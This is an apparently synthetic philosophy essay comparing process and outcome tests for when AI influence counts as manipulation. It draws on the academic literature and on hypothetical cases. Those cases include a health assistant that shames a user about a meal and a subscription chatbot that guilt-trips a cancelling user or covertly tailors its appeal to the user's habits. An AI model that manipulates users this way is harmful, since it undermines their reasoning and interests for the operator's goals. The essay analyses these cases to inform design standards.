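# Process and Outcome Tests for Manipulation by AI Systems

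## What are the two tests, and where do they disagree?

Most people distinguish manipulation from both honest argument and force. Someone who manipulates may flatter, frighten, mislead or wear another person down instead of giving reasons or making a threat. Philosophers have discussed manipulation mainly in connection with medical consent, advertising and politics, but AI developers now have to think about it too. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that hundreds of millions of people encounter AI-generated content every day, and that this content can shape their opinions, purchases and actions. Much of that influence does no harm, and some of it helps. Designers who want to prevent manipulation while keeping helpful influence need a test to tell them apart, and two simple cases show why choosing one is hard.

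*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) describes a hypothetical digital health assistant that draws on a user's recent purchases to produce the message "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal". Suppose the user feels bad, orders differently from then on, and ends up healthier.

The other case comes from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024). An AI system gives someone good reasons to eat a healthier diet. The person is convinced, acts on them, and develops restrictive eating habits or an eating disorder. The system didn't lie or exploit a vulnerability, and its advice was sound, though limited.

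Something different went wrong in each case. A process test classifies influence as manipulative based on how it works on the person's reasoning, while an outcome test looks at its effect on the person's interests, beliefs, choices or preferences. Under the process test, the shaming message is manipulative because it influenced the person through shame when it should have used reasons, and the diet advice is not manipulative. On its simplest reading, the outcome test gives the opposite result in both cases.

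*Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney 2024) defends another version of the outcome test, on which a statement is manipulative if it tends to move someone's behaviour away from what they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, meaning that they have been given all the available relevant information and enough time to think. The standard here is the person's own informed judgement, which may differ from what is best for their health. Because the test concerns what a statement tends to do, diet advice that helps nearly everyone could pass even if it injures a few people.

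*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of the two remaining combinations, in which the tests agree.

| Process | Outcome | Example | Process test | Outcome test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | An assistant explains what exercise does for the heart, and the user takes it up (Gabriel and colleagues) | Permits | Permits |
| Good | Bad | Sound diet advice leads to an eating disorder (El-Sayed and colleagues) | Permits | Forbids |
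| Bad | Good | A shaming message leads to better health (Klenk) | Forbids | Permits |
| Bad | Bad | A fitness assistant hides the risks of over-exercise and plays on body image, and the user gets injured (Gabriel and colleagues) | Forbids | Forbids |

El-Sayed and colleagues describe the same pattern in terms of harm. Process harm is harm that a method of influence does to a person's autonomy or reasoning, regardless of the result. Outcome harm comes from the belief or behaviour that the influence produces. On their account, manipulation always involves process harm and rational persuasion never does, but either can lead to outcome harm. They also expect the two harms to occur together, because people are less likely to choose well when someone has exploited their biases. If the two always occurred together, the two middle rows of the table would be nearly empty and a designer could use whichever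 test was easier to run.

Comparing the two tests is informative only if "outcome" means what the influence led to. If lost autonomy itself counts as a bad outcome, then the shamed user has been harmed and the tests no longer disagree in the third row. But an auditor could find that harm only by examining how the message worked, which is the process test.

### The vocabulary of influence

Influence, the widest term, covers every way in which one party affects what another believes, wants or does. It can be unintended, as in Klenk's example of a very tall person who intimidates others. Coercion is influence that leaves someone no acceptable alternative, as a threat of violence does. El-Sayed and colleagues define persuasion as influence on a person's beliefs or actions that the person could, at least in theory, resist.

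Rational persuasion is persuasion through relevant facts, sound reasons or trustworthy evidence that the person can assess. El-Sayed and colleagues therefore do not count a good argument as rational persuasion if it is made in a language or in technical terms that the listener cannot follow.

Deception is an attempt to cause a false belief. El-Sayed and colleagues treat it as a special case of manipulation, while Gabriel and colleagues leave the relation between the two open. Cohen (2020), in *Manipulation and Deception*, argues that some manipulation causes false beliefs without being deception. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) uses "persuasion" only for open appeals to conscious deliberation, which excludes manipulation. This choice matters little as long as a standard states it explicitly.

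Bengio and colleagues report that experts commonly use "manipulation" to mean influencing someone, in order to achieve a goal, without their full awareness or understanding. They contrast it with honest and rational argument that leads people to authentically endorse their new beliefs. The first half of that contrast concerns process, but the second half adds a condition about the result. They also report that researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence, so it seems safer to begin with the things people call manipulation.

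The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which its author revised substantially in March 2026, begins this way. Irving wants Tonya to do X, Tonya means to do Y, and Irving has run out of reasons to offer. He might:

- charm her into wanting to please him;
- exaggerate the advantages of X;
- make her feel guilty for preferring Y;
- nag her;
- make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his (gaslighting);
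- make it clear that he will sulk or withdraw his friendship if she does Y (emotional blackmail).

The entry lists ten such tactics, and they have little in common. Exaggeration gives Tonya a false picture, whereas nagging hides nothing and need not misinform her. Charm may even be pleasant. Anyone who proposes a process test has to find a feature these tactics share or settle for a list.

None of the descriptions of these tactics mentions whether X is good for Tonya. People recognise the guilt trip without asking how things turned out for her. Ordinary usage therefore leans towards the process test, though context still matters. According to the entry, making Tonya feel guilty about Y may not be manipulative if Y is seriously immoral. Similarly, the message from Klenk's health assistant would seem less manipulative if the user had done something shameful, but ordering a meal is seldom shameful.

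An outcome test that classifies sound diet advice as manipulation therefore extends the word beyond its ordinary meaning. Tarsney argues for holding AI systems to stricter standards than people, even if "manipulation" then covers conduct that nobody would call manipulative in a human, because these systems can produce persuasive text in unprecedented quantity and may come to do it with unprecedented skill.

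### What manipulation is, and why it is wrong

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the question of identification (which influences are manipulative) from that of evaluation (when and why manipulation is wrong). The philosopher Allen Wood objects to answering both at once by defining manipulation as wrongful influence, much as "murder" means wrongful homicide. He argues that moral argument should point to facts about a situation that give reasons for condemning it, and such a definition points to none. An instruction not to influence users wrongfully would also give an engineer little guidance.

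Even if the identification question has its own answer, we still have to decide how bad it is for an act to be manipulative. In the encyclopedia's variation on the story, Tonya has hidden a bomb in a city and Irving is interrogating her. If manipulation is absolutely wrong, Irving may not guilt-trip her into revealing the bomb's location, however many people die, and few philosophers accept that conclusion.

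A more popular view is that manipulation is pro tanto wrong, meaning that an act's being manipulative always counts against it, though other considerations can outweigh this. It still counts when outweighed, so if Irving could learn the location without manipulating Tonya, he ought to do it that way. The view that manipulation is prima facie wrong is weaker. It holds only that there is a presumption against manipulation, and in some settings the presumption fails completely, so there is nothing to outweigh. Misdirection in a game is a plausible example. Marcia Baron has defended a combination of the two views, on which the presumption sometimes fails, but manipulation is pro tanto wrong wherever the presumption holds.

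A less dramatic example is closer to the health assistant case. Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is wavering, and Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. Most people would probably say that he did the right thing on balance, but that it would have been better to find another way. The second judgement is hard to explain if manipulation is wrong only when and because it harms its target, since Tonya benefited. According to the encyclopedia, few people, if any, defend that view.

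El-Sayed and colleagues adopt the pro tanto view. The encyclopedia also reports an opposing argument from Shlomo Cohen that manipulation is not even typically bad, because so much of it, such as calming another person's insecurities, helps people get along in everyday life.

Designers therefore have to decide separately whether a message is manipulative and whether to forbid it. They can agree that the shaming message is manipulative and still ask whether the gain in health outweighs the wrong. Klenk leaves this question open and notes the complication that some users may knowingly choose a health assistant that uses such tactics. Separating the two decisions removes some of the conflict between the tests, because process determines what counts as manipulation and outcomes help determine whether to allow it. The diet case remains unresolved because, under a process test, it involves no manipulation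 to weigh. Either another safety rule has to address the harm, or the test for manipulation has to consider outcomes.

### What a design standard needs

A dictionary definition only has to match how people use a word, but a standard for AI systems also has to be usable while people disagree about whether these systems have intentions. The traditional definition of deception requires an intention to create a belief that the speaker takes to be false. Tarsney observes that it is controversial whether current systems have beliefs or intentions at all, and that it would be hard to establish particular ones even if they did. If a standard depends on settling that debate, developers won't be able to apply it when they need to.

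Developers need those verdicts before release, which Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* is a reason not to rely on outcomes alone. An evaluator can reliably capture the model's behaviour in advance, but cannot ethically inflict real harm on volunteers to find out whether the system would cause it. They read the EU's AI Act as defining harmful manipulation mainly through outcomes, because Article 5 prohibits the practices it covers only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. But judging whether a practice is "likely to cause" harm requires a forecast, and how a system tries to influence people is an obvious basis for one.

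People outside the company must also be able to check the verdict. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, asks each organisation to define criteria that separate legitimate influence from unacceptable manipulation in its own setting, and to monitor interactions against them. This is sensible, but defining the criteria is the hard part, and the framework leaves that to the organisation. Klenk doubts that a message's wording can show whether it is manipulative, since "you promised to give it to me!" could be part of a guilt trip or an innocent conversation. Tarsney worries that if checkers must decide what is truly good for people, the standard will end up promoting the values of developers or regulators, and therefore wants a test based on what users themselves would endorse.

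Finally, the standard should make few mistakes in either direction. A false positive is acceptable influence that a test forbids, and a false negative is manipulative influence that it permits. Klenk shows that the popular definition of manipulation as hidden influence produces both. It catches too much because many legitimate decisions rest on mental processes hidden from the person who makes them. It also misses the estate agent who fills a house with the scent of fresh cookies for buyers who know what the agent is doing. Broadening the definition does not solve the problem. Klenk discusses a proposal by Kenton and colleagues, who combined several criteria because they considered wider coverage safer, but conceded that the result might be too broad. False positives matter because, as Bengio and colleagues warn, efforts to minimise manipulation could make AI systems less useful, for instance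 in education. According to *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, current frameworks cannot yet reliably tell beneficial support, legitimate persuasion and manipulation apart.

Counting errors is not entirely neutral, because forbidding the shaming message is a false positive only if the message was acceptable, and the two sides dispute whether it was. The fairest comparisons will use cases where nearly everyone agrees, such as a passenger shouting to warn a driver or a fraudster posing as a child in distress.

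Klenk distinguishes two criteria for choosing a definition, which differ in whether these practical demands count. By the narrow criterion, a definition is appropriate if it captures all and only the cases of manipulation, whether or not anyone can use it. The broad criterion also gives weight to moral and practical considerations, including whether designers can apply the definition and what happens when they do. The hidden-influence definition seems easy to apply, which counts in its favor under the broad criterion, but it can also lead regulators to train potential victims to spot tricks when they should be restraining the manipulators, which counts against it.

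Klenk does not say which criterion should take priority. By the narrow criterion, the outcome test does much worse than the process test, because it can count sound diet advice as manipulation, which hardly anyone would. Tarsney's version of the outcome test does somewhat better by the broad criterion, since it needs no theory of what goes on inside the system, but it is weaker at providing verdicts before release, which that criterion also demands.

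Even the broad criterion has limits. Klenk imagines a generative AI system that gradually changes its users' views about manipulation until they regard covert influence and induced mistakes as legitimate persuasion. Designers should refuse to adopt a definition that followed those users' opinions, even though it would be easy to apply and would produce few complaints.

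## What does it mean for influence to bypass reason?

Defenders of a process test often say that manipulation bypasses the target's reason. The phrase is a metaphor, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is not always clear whether writers mean it to define manipulation or only to describe it. A designer needs a definition, so it matters whether the phrase can serve as one.

It seems natural to think that manipulation bypasses reason, because manipulation is supposed to contrast with rational persuasion, which engages a person's ability to think a matter through. But "bypass" can be read in several ways, from a strict reading on which very little counts as manipulation to looser ones on which a great deal does.

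### Influence without any deliberation

On the literal version of this idea, influence is manipulative when it produces behaviour with no input from rational deliberation. Suppose that flashing the words "Drink Coke" on a cinema screen, too briefly for anyone to notice, made people buy a Coke. They would have acted without deliberating, and almost everyone would call that manipulation. Hypnosis and behavioural conditioning, as popularly imagined, work the same way.

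The philosopher Eric Cave describes a more ordinary way to bypass reason, which he calls motive manipulation. According to the encyclopedia, Cave distinguishes concerns, which are conscious attitudes in favour of something, from motives that the person is not conscious of, and defines motive manipulation as influence that engages the unconscious ones. A dealer who sold a sports car by stirring up the buyer's unacknowledged rivalry with a brother would be doing this. The buyer, unaware of the rivalry, can't weigh it against the price.

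These cases are convincing, but very little else resembles them. According to the encyclopedia, the popular picture of subliminal advertising and hypnosis is almost certainly a wild exaggeration, and none of the ten tactics Irving might try on Tonya completely bypasses her deliberation. When Irving makes Tonya feel guilty about Y, she notices the guilt, thinks about it and changes her mind. If anything, nagging gives her too much to think about. Cave does not claim that all manipulation works through unconscious motives. A literal rule would therefore cover the subliminal advert but miss nearly everything people mean when they complain of manipulation, including the health assistant's shaming message.

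### Influence that stays hidden

A weaker requirement is that the influence escape the person's *conscious* reasoning. The person deliberates, but never considers one of the things influencing their decision. The political theorist Alan Ware suggested an early version of this requirement in 1981. The best-known recent version is in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), which defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by targeting and exploiting vulnerabilities in how they decide. The influence is covert if the target is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision.

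This account handles framing best. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when the surgeon describes it as having a 90% survival rate than a 10% fatality rate. A patient may think for days and be able to list every consideration they weighed without listing the wording. According to Susser and colleagues, people live under constant influence without feeling constantly manipulated because they can usually notice an influence and allow for it. A patient who realised that the surgeon had picked the flattering number could restate it as a fatality rate and see whether the operation still looked like a good idea, but hiding the influence takes that opportunity away.

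The fact that some influence is unavoidable does not excuse choosing it for its effect. A surgeon might object that no wording is neutral, since even someone who gives both numbers has to give one of them first. The encyclopedia answers with the example of a passenger on a packed subway train, who cannot help bumping into people but is not therefore entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

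Hiddenness also solves what Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, calls the demarcation dilemma. When an influence is open, it is hard to say what was wrong with it if the target goes along willingly, and it starts to look like coercion if the target goes along unwillingly. This seems to leave no room for manipulation as a separate category. Requiring manipulation to be hidden keeps it distinct from both kinds of open influence.

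A lot of manipulation is visible to the people it targets. The estate agent's cookies, an example from Anne Barnhill, may work even on buyers who know what the smell is for. Klenk pairs this example with the "roach motel", a service that wears customers down when they try to cancel. These customers often know what the company is doing.

Barnhill also describes a father who doesn't want his daughter Janice to visit New York, which he thinks is dangerous. He spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. In a nastier case from Moti Gorin, an employee who wants a promotion tries to get a rival, a recovering alcoholic, to start drinking again. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and praises drunkenness, and he doesn't hide his aim.

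Susser and colleagues, who defend the hidden-influence view, suspect that open guilt-tripping is usually a failed attempt at the covert kind. On their account, someone who does it often may be a manipulative person but, strictly speaking, has manipulated only the people who were unaware of it. That might describe a clumsy salesman, but not Janice's father, whose tactic works without concealment. Radim Belohrad, another defender, argues that manipulators hide their intentions, which always differ from the ones they project. This is true of Iago, but a teenager who nags for a new phone is open about wanting one.

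Perhaps the most promising reply is that the house buyers know about the cookies but not how much the smell adds to their offer. In the paper on generative AI, Klenk asks what exactly has to stay hidden. It could be the intended result, the psychological mechanism or the way the message was produced. If people must understand the mechanism before an influence counts as open, hardly any influence is open, since few of us could explain how a friend's tone of voice affects us. If it is enough to know that someone is trying to sway you and roughly how, the cookies are open and the counterexample stands. Only this less demanding standard seems usable.

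Klenk's further objection, which doesn't rely on intuitions about cookies, is that the hidden-influence view makes manipulation depend on how alert the target is, when it should depend on what the manipulator does. In his example, a car salesman tries to appeal to buyers' pride by asking them to imagine what their colleagues will think. One buyer sees through it and another doesn't. On the hidden-influence view, the salesman has manipulated only the second buyer, though he did the same thing to both. This would also be awkward for an auditor, since a single message from an AI system would be manipulative for some readers and not for others. Redefining manipulation as *attempted* hidden influence would solve this problem, and Susser and colleagues come close to that definition when they call the attempt at covertness central. But the new definition still wouldn't count what Janice's father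 does as manipulation.

### Nonrational influence of any kind

We can count the father and the estate agent as manipulators if we define manipulation by the kind of influence used rather than by whether it is hidden. Joseph Raz, quoted in the encyclopedia, wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, does not change a person's options but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". On one version of this idea, influence is manipulative whenever it brings something nonrational into a person's deliberation. Guilt, charm and the smell of baking would all count, whether hidden or not.

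Many harmless influences also bypass reason, such as graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview. We could call these harmless manipulation but, as the encyclopedia observes, we would still need to know what separates them from the kind worth forbidding.

The bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby divides nonrational influence into influence that bypasses reasoning and influence that counters it. A default option bypasses reasoning when people leave it in place without thinking about it. Influence counters reasoning when a strong feeling or desire pushes against the conclusion someone was reaching. Janice still had her reasons for going to New York when she cancelled, but her guilt was stronger.

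This explains why the literal version misses so much. It covers only bypassing, and many of Irving's tactics counter Tonya's reasoning while she is fully engaged in it. The distinction also matters in practice. Someone may reconsider a default once it is pointed out, but Janice already knows that her father is using guilt, so pointing it out gives her no new information.

Countering a person's reasoning is not always manipulative, though. Suppose a man who has had four drinks is arguing himself into driving home. His reasoning is bad, but he abandons it only when a friend horrifies him by making him picture the child he might hit. To classify the friend correctly, we have to judge whether the man's reasoning was good, so "countering reason" has to mean countering *good* reasoning.

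*Defining Manipulation* (2025) proposes a broader definition: manipulation is influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". This covers trickery and covert influence and sounds right, but applying it also takes judgement. The word "respect" doesn't settle whether the friend's appeal respected the drinker's capacity for choice.

### The dilemma

The encyclopedia combines these failures into a dilemma that turns out to have three parts. The health assistant's shaming message shows how it works.

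1. Take "bypassing" literally. The user reads the message, feels ashamed, thinks and decides. Nothing has bypassed deliberation, so the message is permitted, along with most of what people call manipulation.
2. Take it loosely, to cover any nonrational influence. Shame is not an argument, so the test forbids the message. But it also forbids the friend's appeal to the drunk driver.
3. To spare the friend, widen "reason" to include fitting emotions. Many critics think that philosophers separated reason from emotion too sharply anyway. Horror is a fitting response to the prospect of killing a child, so the friend's appeal now passes. Whether the assistant's message passes depends on whether shame is a fitting response to ordering a meal.

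The test gives the right result here because shame is not a fitting response to ordering a meal. But that result depends entirely on a view about when people ought to feel ashamed, and the idea of bypassing reason adds nothing to it. To use the test to identify manipulative emotional appeals, we must already know most of the answer.

The encyclopedia concludes only that the most obvious readings of "bypassing" face serious challenges, and leaves open that a better one might work. The question that remains at the third step is also narrower than the original, and sometimes easy to answer, since people can often tell whether a fear is out of proportion to the risk. But anyone who judges messages this way is testing for faulty emotions instead of bypassing, an approach close to Robert Noggle's view of manipulation as trickery.

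### Influence that makes deliberation worse

Three philosophers quoted in the encyclopedia have tried another approach, which keeps the idea that manipulation is hostile to reason but drops the claim that it bypasses reason.

- Jason Hanna (2015) suggests that manipulation, or at least some of it, is the intentional use of nonrational means that affect the target's deliberation for the worse.
- Moti Gorin (2018) describes it as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. It need not bypass or subvert the target's rationality, which leaves room for manipulating people with perfectly good reasons.
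- Massimo Renzo (2025) holds that manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond adequately to their reasons for action, in order to make them fall short.

Renzo's account is the most developed. On his view, manipulators use the target's rational faculties instead of bypassing them. Janice's father, for example, could not manipulate a daughter who didn't care whether she was treating her parents well. Renzo also allows that people can fall short either by failing to do what they have reason to do or by doing it for the wrong reason.

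The second possibility gives much better verdicts than the other versions. A simple outcome test permits the shaming message. Improving one's health is a good reason to order something else, but the user acted out of shame. If the message was meant to work that way, the second possibility lets Renzo call it manipulative without pointing to any bad result. Sound diet advice passes because it helps people respond to their reasons, even if a few of them later come to harm. The friend's appeal to the drunk driver also passes because it improved his deliberation.

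However, "reasons" can mean many things. The encyclopedia lists objective, subjective, moral, prudential, procedural and other kinds, and objects that nobody can properly evaluate this approach until its defenders say which kinds matter. The choice changes the verdict on Janice's father. Her parents really will be frightened, and sparing them that fear is a moral reason for her to stay at home. If moral reasons count, he is drawing her attention to a genuine reason and at worst exaggerating its weight. If only her own interests count, he is getting her to act on something irrelevant. And if New York is as dangerous as he believes, she has an objective reason to stay away that she hasn't recognised, so her guilt leads her to the right decision for the wrong reason.

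The last step of the dilemma therefore returns in a new form, because we now have to say which reasons count instead of which emotions are fitting. I think the approach still makes progress, because it gets past the first two steps. It covers open tactics without counting every appeal to feeling as manipulation. The choice of reasons also doesn't always matter. Gorin's recovering alcoholic has moral, prudential and objective reasons to stay sober, and her colleague's campaign is manipulative whichever of them we use.

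Where the choice between subjective and objective reasons matters, the two simplest options both have problems. Subjective reasons depend on what a person believes. A parent fooled by a fraudster posing as their child in distress has an excellent subjective reason to send money, so a test based only on subjective reasons would not classify the fraud as manipulation. Objective reasons depend on how things really are. If they include the user's welfare, whoever applies the test must decide what is good for the user, and Tarsney did not want developers and regulators to make that judgement.

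A compromise is to count the reasons that the person would recognise if they had the relevant facts and time to think. This is very close to Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions, so the process test and his outcome test would use nearly the same standard. The tests would still give different results in some cases. If an assistant shames a user into choosing a meal that they would have endorsed on reflection, the influence passes Tarsney's test because the user's behaviour has not moved away from what they would endorse. Renzo would still count it as manipulation because the user acted for the wrong reason.

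Calling someone's deliberation "worse" also requires a baseline. In *Manipulation in Politics and Public Policy* (2024), Dowding and Oprea complain that many philosophical accounts ignore how far actual people fall short of the rational ideal. If the baseline is an ideal reasoner, almost everyone is deliberating badly before the influence begins. It seems more sensible to compare people with how they would have deliberated without the influence. But that test would clear a salesman who finds a customer already in a panic and makes a bad offer before the panic passes, because he takes advantage of the customer's poor reasoning without making it worse.

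### What each version would require of a chatbot

Suppose someone tells the chatbot in a language-learning app that they want to cancel their subscription, and the company wants them to stay. The table applies each version to four replies the chatbot might give.

| Reply | Literal bypass | Hidden influence | Nonrational influence | Worse deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that pausing is free and keeps the user's progress | Permits | Permits | Permits | Permits |
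| Mentions that most learners stay, having secretly inferred from past chats that this user tends to follow the crowd | Permits | Forbids | Forbids | Probably forbids |
| Asks, "After all our work together, you're giving up on me?" | Permits | Permits | Forbids | Forbids |
| Describes ordering dinner in Lisbon, on the trip for which the user signed up | Permits | Permits | Forbids | Permits if the trip still matters to the user |

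A rule that banned only influence that literally bypasses reason might stop a companion app from expressing affection on a schedule designed to condition its users. But most chatbot developers could comply without changing anything, because users read everything their chatbots write.

A rule against hidden influence would mainly require disclosure. The chatbot would have to say that it is trying to keep the customer and that it chose the line about other learners to suit this customer's habits. Klenk points out that, on one reading, any influence from generative AI would count as manipulative unless the system declared that AI had produced it. But disclosure would not address the guilt trip in the third reply, which is already obvious to the user.

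Forbidding all nonrational influence would rule out the guilt trip, but also the dinner in Lisbon and probably any encouragement meant to keep a discouraged learner going. Developers would also struggle to comply, because every sentence has some tone, and even a flat tone affects people.

The rule against making deliberation worse would let the chatbot be warm and vivid, as long as this helped the user decide well. The developers would have to specify what deciding well means, and the chatbot would need to know something about the user. If the user has forgotten why they signed up, a reminder of Lisbon may help them weigh the decision. If they called off the trip last week because of a divorce, the chatbot would exploit a hope that no longer gives them a reason to pay by using the same words. A reviewer who saw only the reply could not tell these cases apart, but the chatbot could ask whether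 the user still plans to go.

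## Do trickery and pressure accounts draw the line better?

The friend who horrified the drinker and the health assistant that shamed its user both worked through emotion, but only the drinker's horror fitted the facts. Trickery accounts use that difference to define manipulation as leading someone into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or an unwarranted fear, whether through argument or emotion.

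Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares the manipulator to someone adjusting another person's "psychological levers". There is one each for belief, desire and emotion, and each has ideal settings. To act manipulatively is to try to move a lever away from its ideal, or further away, since few of us start with ideal beliefs or emotions. The ideals are roughly these:

- Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the ones that are relevant to the matter at hand. Lies violate the first requirement. Red herrings violate the second, and so does burying the important facts under trivial ones.
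- Desires should match what the person believes there is most reason to do. Temptation works against this.
- Emotions should rest on true beliefs, suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. Noggle's character Jack reminds his partner Jill that she may lose her job, so that she will be too anxious to argue about whose family to visit for the holidays. Her anxiety is reasonable but has no bearing on the holidays.

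Shakespeare's Iago interferes with belief, attention and emotion together. He hints that Desdemona is unfaithful until Othello treats innocent things as evidence, such as a handkerchief found in Cassio's possession. Iago keeps drawing Othello's attention to suspicions that Iago knows are false. Othello's jealousy is inappropriate because it rests on a false belief, and it leads him to kill Desdemona. A literal bypass test would miss this manipulation because Othello reasons constantly, using material that Iago chose to mislead him.

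Claudia Mills gave a narrower account in 1995, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, on which manipulators knowingly offer bad reasons disguised as good ones. This covers Iago's "evidence" equally well, but Noggle objects that some manipulators don't offer reasons at all. B. F. Skinner's students supposedly gave him no reason to lecture from the hallway, but soon had him doing so by paying attention to him only when he stepped towards the door.

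The great advantage of Noggle's account is that the same technique can be manipulative or harmless, depending on which way the person using it means to move someone. On this account, a therapist who uses conditioning to bring a patient's desires into line with the patient's own judgement is not manipulating the patient. The friend's appeal to the drunk driver is not manipulative for the same reason.

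### Faulty by whose standard?

Reasonable people disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or only annoyance, so Noggle's account needs a standard for which response is ideal. He considers the facts, the target's own view and the influencer's view, and chooses the influencer's. You manipulate people if you try to move them away from what *you* think is ideal for them. Manipulation is then like lying, since someone who sincerely asserts a falsehood is mistaken but hasn't lied. People can also follow a rule against manipulation defined this way, because they can know their own intentions.

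The drawback is that sincere influence never counts as manipulation. A racist who stirs up racial fears that he thinks people ought to feel has not manipulated them, though Noggle adds that the racist's conduct may be even worse than manipulation. Gillian Brock offered Noggle the counterexample of a sincere advertiser, and he replied that this advertiser isn't manipulative either. Jason Hanna prefers an objective standard, according to the encyclopedia, while Anne Barnhill thinks ordinary usage is inconsistent here.

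The choice of standard determines what evidence an auditor of an AI developer would need. Under the influencer's standard, the auditor has to find out what the company thought its users ought to believe and feel. An internal memo admitting that customers' fears were groundless would be decisive evidence of manipulation. But a company that had convinced itself that its supplement cures anxiety could pass the audit even if it built a chatbot to frighten people into buying the supplement.

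The evidence is hard to get even between two people. Noggle notes that to decide whether Smith manipulated Jones into being angry, we would have to know how angry Smith thinks Jones should be, how angry he thinks Jones already is, and what effect he expects to have. He concludes that we should encourage people to feel guilty about their own manipulation instead of setting up a system of blame or punishment, but this is of little use to a regulator. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, argues that many cases of algorithmic curation lack the manipulative intention or attitude that standard accounts presuppose.

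An objective standard would instead have the developer compare users' resulting beliefs with the facts, and their fears with the real risks. This is feasible for a claim about survival rates, but much harder for how guilty someone should feel about cancelling a gym membership. Under this standard, honest errors also count as manipulation. A chatbot that repeats outdated medical advice leaves its user with a false belief, but most people would call that a mistake. The objective standard still suits AI systems better, because a company's sincerity doesn't protect its users, but it needs a further condition to exclude honest errors.

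### Where outcomes come in

Barnhill's own definition, also quoted in the encyclopedia, adds an outcome test about the target's interests to a trickery account. She defines manipulation as directly influencing people so that they fall short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion "in ways typically not in [their] self-interest", or likely not in their interest in the present context.

Either way of going against someone's interest is enough. So if unfitting shame usually harms people, the health assistant's message counts as manipulative even though this user ended up healthier. Sound diet advice that leads to an eating disorder does not count, because it didn't work through a faulty state of mind. Barnhill's definition gives the same verdicts as a process test in both cases, but applying it to the first case requires knowing what shame usually does to people.

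Robert Goodin had already combined the two kinds of condition in 1980. He asked whether the influence was deceptive, which is a question about method, and whether it went against the target's "putative will", meaning what the target would otherwise have decided. The second question is about the resulting choice. Some philosophers' definitions therefore do not fit neatly into either the process or the outcome category.

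Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, argues that manipulation doesn't require a bad outcome. In one of his examples, a politician who doesn't care about the environment wins an election by giving voters good arguments for protecting it. The voters may get a result that is good both objectively and by their own standards. Klenk considers this manipulation, but many people would call it ordinary politics, so the example is weaker than he needs.

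Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, reads even Noggle's original account as focusing on outcomes, because it judges influence by the state of mind it is meant to produce and not by how it produces that state. This sense of "outcome" differs from Barnhill's, which concerns the person's interests. A false belief is both a flaw in someone's reasoning and a result of what another person did, so a trickery account can be described as a process test or an outcome test. Cohen objects that the method of influence matters too. For example, people who have done wrong ought to feel guilty, but someone can still "rub it in" manipulatively.

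### Making refusal costly

Klenk describes a husband, Mark, who is a horrible cook and tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he has made. Carola can give in without believing anything false, and if Mark means the threat, her fear is appropriate too. This looks like a clear case of manipulation, but it is hard to identify any way in which Mark tricks her.

Pressure accounts start from cases like an early one in Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King's 1986 book on informed consent, which the encyclopedia quotes. A physician wants a patient to take a medically necessary drug and makes it clear that refusal will be upsetting. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best course, but feels intimidated, wants a better relationship with the doctor, and agrees. Refusing would have been awkward but not overwhelmingly difficult. Faden and colleagues place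 such cases between rational persuasion and coercion, and call them manipulation.

The patient may not have made any error. The doctor's displeasure is a real drawback of refusing, and a patient who will need the same doctor next month could be right to avoid it. Taking the drug was also good for the patient's health. Tests for faulty reasoning or for harm might therefore detect nothing wrong. The doctor seems to have acted wrongly by attaching a penalty to refusal that had nothing to do with whether the drug would help.

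According to the encyclopedia, most philosophers associated with the pressure account hold only that some manipulation is pressure. Iago manipulates Othello without penalizing him for doubt, and someone who lists an option first because people tend to choose the first item doesn't penalize them for choosing another. The account is better understood as claiming that non-coercive pressure is sufficient for manipulation but not necessary.

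Even this may be too strong. "If you don't accept that job offer, I will leave you" could be a threat, manipulative pressure or a fair warning about the consequences of the choice, and Cohen argues that we can tell which only from the relationship between the two people.

The amount of pressure doesn't determine whether an act is manipulative either. In another of Cohen's examples, a gang member demands your shoes and threatens to beat you up, while a rich man who enjoys toying with people offers you a million dollars for them. You might find the offer harder to refuse, but the threat is coercion and the offer is at most manipulation. A rule that limited how much pressure chatbots could apply would have the same problem, because a cancellation fee the customer agreed to and a chatbot's wounded tone might be equally unpleasant, but only the tone seems manipulative.

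### Joining the two with "or"

Since some manipulation looks like trickery and some like pressure, a definition could allow either. Joel Rudinow took this approach in 1978, using a case that Noggle (2021) retells in *Manipulation in Politics*. Smith asks a psychiatric clinic to admit him, and the admitting officer refuses because the clinic is overburdened. Smith announces that he will climb the water tower and make such a scene that the officer will have to admit him. The police talk him down and bring him back half an hour later, and the clinic admits him. Smith tricked the police into thinking he was a suicide risk, and he pressured the officer, who knew about the plan but no longer had a workable alternative to admitting him.

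Rudinow first defined manipulation as an attempt to influence someone by deception, pressure or playing on a supposed weakness. He then decided, according to the encyclopedia, that pressure is manipulative only when the manipulator aims it at a weakness that should make the target unable to resist. His final definition therefore mentions only deception and playing on weakness. It excludes hard bargaining between equals but includes an app that times its offers for the hours when a user is loneliest.

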